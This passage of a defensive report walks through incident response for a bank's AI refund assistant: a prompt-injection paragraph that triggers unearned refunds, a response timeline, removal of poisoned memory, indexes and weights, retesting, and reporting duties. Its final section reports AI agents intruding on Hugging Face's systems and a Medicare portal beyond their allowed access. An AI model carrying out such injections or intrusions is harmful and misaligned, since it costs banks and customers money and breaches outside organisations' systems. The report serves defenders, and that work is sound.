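The Coalition for Secure AI recommends different measures for different types of system. For an agent, it recommends disabling tools and tightening permissions. For a system that retrieves documents, it recommends quarantining the source. For a basic language model, its recommendations include lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. This could backfire against prompt injection, because less randomness favours the model's likeliest response. If a model follows an attacker's instruction 70 per cent of the time, lowering the temperature could make it do so nearly every time.

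The bank has to check before an incident whether its staff can take over from the AI system. If one message in 50 leads to a refund request, staff would face 4,000 requests a day. At three minutes each, that is 200 hours of work, or 25 eight-hour shifts. The bank might have staff handle only requests over $50 and ask the other customers to wait.

Somebody also needs the authority to act. In the coalition's example table of roles, the AI engineer is responsible for declaring an incident and taking a model offline, the incident commander is accountable for both, and the analyst on shift isn't listed. The coalition tells organisations to adapt the table, and the bank should do so by letting an analyst who sees refunds leaving at three in the morning withdraw the refund permission herself, because that step is easy to reverse. Switching off the whole assistant can require the CISO or a named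 deputy.

Agents could also contain the incidents they cause. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which developers write rules in near-plain English. Each rule names the tool that activates it, a condition to check after the agent uses that tool, and a remedy. Under one example rule, the agent deletes a sensitive file if it has copied the file to an unprotected folder. After an incident, the agent ends its task and writes a new rule to block similar plans. In the researchers' own tests on three types of agent, the system detected more than 90 per cent of incidents, and its remedies and new rules worked more than 95 per cent of the time.

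That speed would be useful, but the design is a poor fit for the refund assistant. The agent judges whether something has gone wrong using some of the same context that may contain the thief's instruction. The check also comes after the tool call. An agent can still delete a copied file at that point, but the $180 may already have gone to a stranger and would be hard to recover.

### Removing a cause that lies in data or weights

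With ordinary software, the team deletes the intruder's program, closes the flaw and changes the passwords. For an AI agent, the team also has to find everything the attack left behind. Dehghantanha sorts attacks by where their effects persist, such as the session, stored memory, the search index, an agent's working files, access tokens and the channel that delivers updates.

Each place needs its own remedy. Ending the conversation removes an instruction that lasts only for the session. If the assistant has saved a note that a certain customer's refunds are already approved, somebody has to delete the note, because restarting the software won't remove it. If the instruction was in a help page, engineers have to correct the page and rebuild the part of the search index that covers it, because the index holds its own copy of the text and a numerical version used for searching. The bank also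 has to keep the hostile emails out of later training data. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tracking which users' messages end up in that data.

Repairing a model's weights takes longer. If thieves have poisoned the fraud model, the data scientists first stop the monthly retraining so that the next version doesn't learn from the same payments. They then remove the suspect records, retrain on a trusted copy of the data, and test the result, which could take days. In the meantime, an ordinary rule can send every payment at the affected merchant to a person for review.

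The coalition advises organisations to fix fundamental vulnerabilities, not just symptoms. Prompt injection has no such fix, so the bank can only remove the conditions that let an injected instruction do damage. Natanzi and Tang list incident response for language-model systems as an open research problem, which is one reason it is hard to declare such an incident over.

### Testing before the assistant returns

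After repairing a server, a security team should check that the flaw is gone and the service works. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends the same checks for AI systems, including attempts to reproduce the attack, followed by a gradual return to service with extra monitoring. The bank needs to make more of these attempts with an AI system than with a server, because the same malicious instruction may fail once and work the next time.

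If 20 attempts all fail, the bank can be 95 per cent confident only that the success rate is below about 14 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes about 300 failures in a row, and the result applies only to attempts of the same kind. A rule in ordinary code needs far fewer tests because it gives the same result each time. The engineer can read the code and try a few cases on either side of each limit.

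The bank should also test the fix on honest requests. A fix that blocks every hostile email but refuses one in ten honest refund requests would turn away 400 customers a day, assuming 4,000 requests a day as before. If the first tests go well, the assistant could handle 5 per cent of refund requests for a day or two while staff check each one.

### Telling providers, customers and regulators

The bank should tell the provider early, because the provider can see whether the same text is reaching its other customers. A useful report contains the model version, the times, the hostile text and the model's output, with customers' details removed. The provider can make the model more resistant, but the bank shouldn't wait for that fix, because the Coalition for Secure AI assigns application-level filtering and incident detection to the organisation that uses the model.

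NIST's slides from its May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is an ongoing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, while reporting is a formal notice to an authority. A company can choose what to share, but the law may dictate what it reports and when.

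New AI laws set short deadlines for reporting some incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Article 73 of the EU's AI Act allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. This duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, so the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules probably limits the article's effect for now. California's law on the most advanced models gives their developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law is likely to cover a few thousand dollars in wrong refunds from the bank's assistant.

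Older laws matter more to a bank than AI-specific ones. A bank may have to report a leak of customer data whether an AI system or a lost laptop caused it. The Cloud Security Alliance says EU rules on financial firms' technology may also apply when an AI-related incident affects critical processes. The legal team should find out which deadlines apply and when each starts, since investigating an AI system's behaviour could easily take longer than the law allows.

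### A playbook for refunds triggered by an email

Suppose a customer finds a paragraph that causes the assistant to treat his purchase as returned. He posts it online, and other people paste it into their own emails. The assistant refunds each order only once, to the original card and for no more than the purchase price, so every payment passes the refund rule and none triggers the rule for mismatched cards.

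| Time | Who acts | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:05 | SOC analyst | Takes a call from a retailer about 12 refunds for goods that nobody returned; looks up the assistant's owner |
| 10:12 | SOC analyst | Finds 31 such refunds since 09:00; declares an incident without deciding on the cause |
| 10:15 | SOC analyst | Notes the assistant's permissions, then withdraws the one for refunds |
| 10:20 | Refund engineer | Holds six refunds that are still in the queue |
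| 10:25 | Application engineer | Copies the conversations, memory, standing prompt, model version and search index |
| 10:30 | Product manager | Sends refund requests to staff and has the assistant tell customers to expect a delay |
| 10:50 | Analyst and application engineer | Find the same paragraph in 29 of the 31 emails and replay it in a test copy |
| 11:30 | Legal and privacy staff | Check whether any reply disclosed data, and which contracts or laws require notice |
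| 12:00 | SOC manager | Reports to the provider and updates the retailer |
| 15:00 | Refund engineer | Adds a rule that pays only if the retailer has recorded a return |
| Next day, 10:00 | Independent tester | Tries the paragraph and new variants, then honest requests |
| Next day, 16:00 | CISO | Lets the assistant handle 5 per cent of refund requests |
| Within two weeks | SOC manager | Holds a review and updates the playbook |

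The analyst stops new refunds 35 minutes before anyone knows the cause. Stopping them early matters because the first evidence is misleading. Thirty-one refunds to 31 customers look more like a fault than a theft, and she might have spent the morning asking the provider about a bad update. In the replay, the test copy requests a refund in 16 of 20 attempts with the paragraph and in none of 20 without it, which identifies the paragraph as the cause.

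The other two customers were honest and had sent their goods back, but the retailer hadn't recorded the returns yet. The bank should therefore check each case before it tries to recover money or accuses anyone. Some of the 29 may have thought they were following a legitimate consumer tip.

At an average of $120, the 29 refunds cost $3,480. If they had continued at the same rate for the 15 hours in the Trellix survey, the bank would have lost about $42,000. The playbook's times are targets, and only a rehearsal can show whether the analysts can meet them.

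The new rule depends on the retailer's records, so a dishonest or careless retailer could still cause wrong refunds. The review should examine this risk and why a retailer noticed before the bank did. The bank could compare refunds with recorded returns every 15 minutes, which needs no AI.

### Two intrusions by AI agents

The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents were intrusions by AI agents, not attacks on a model. The affected organisations had to respond to ordinary intrusions, and the unusual work fell to whoever ran the agents. Raunak and Cihon would classify such cases as misuse or malfunction, where the AI system causes the harm, rather than as attacks on AI.

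According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack and moved to contain them.

The evidence was split between Hugging Face and OpenAI, which helps explain the delay. Hugging Face's records could show what an intruder did on its systems, but OpenAI held the agents' instructions and reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A victim's server logs wouldn't normally reveal that. OpenAI's expectations may also have contributed to the delay. The agents were in what Pogorelec calls a controlled test, and a company that believes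 its agents are confined has little reason to suspect them when it hears about a break-in elsewhere.

Notice took much longer in Australia, where an AI agent gained access to the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June and the government did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later. Pogorelec writes that nobody believes the agent accessed personal medical information.

If the government learned of the access from somebody else, its own monitoring probably hadn't identified it. The 84 days could include both a delay in discovering what the agent had done and a delay between that discovery and the notice. Pogorelec's account doesn't separate these delays or identify the records that revealed the access. The remedy depends on which delay was longer, because better logs would speed up discovery, while giving a named person the duty to notify would speed up the notice.

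A long delay also leaves the victim less time to save evidence. An organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had six days left to save the entries for 18 June, and one that deletes them after 60 days would already have lost them.

The bank could be on either side of such a case. Its assistant might open data at a delivery company that it has no right to see, and the delivery company's staff would have no reason to suspect a bank's customer-service software. The playbook should list a security contact for every outside system the assistant can reach and name the person at the bank who must call those contacts.
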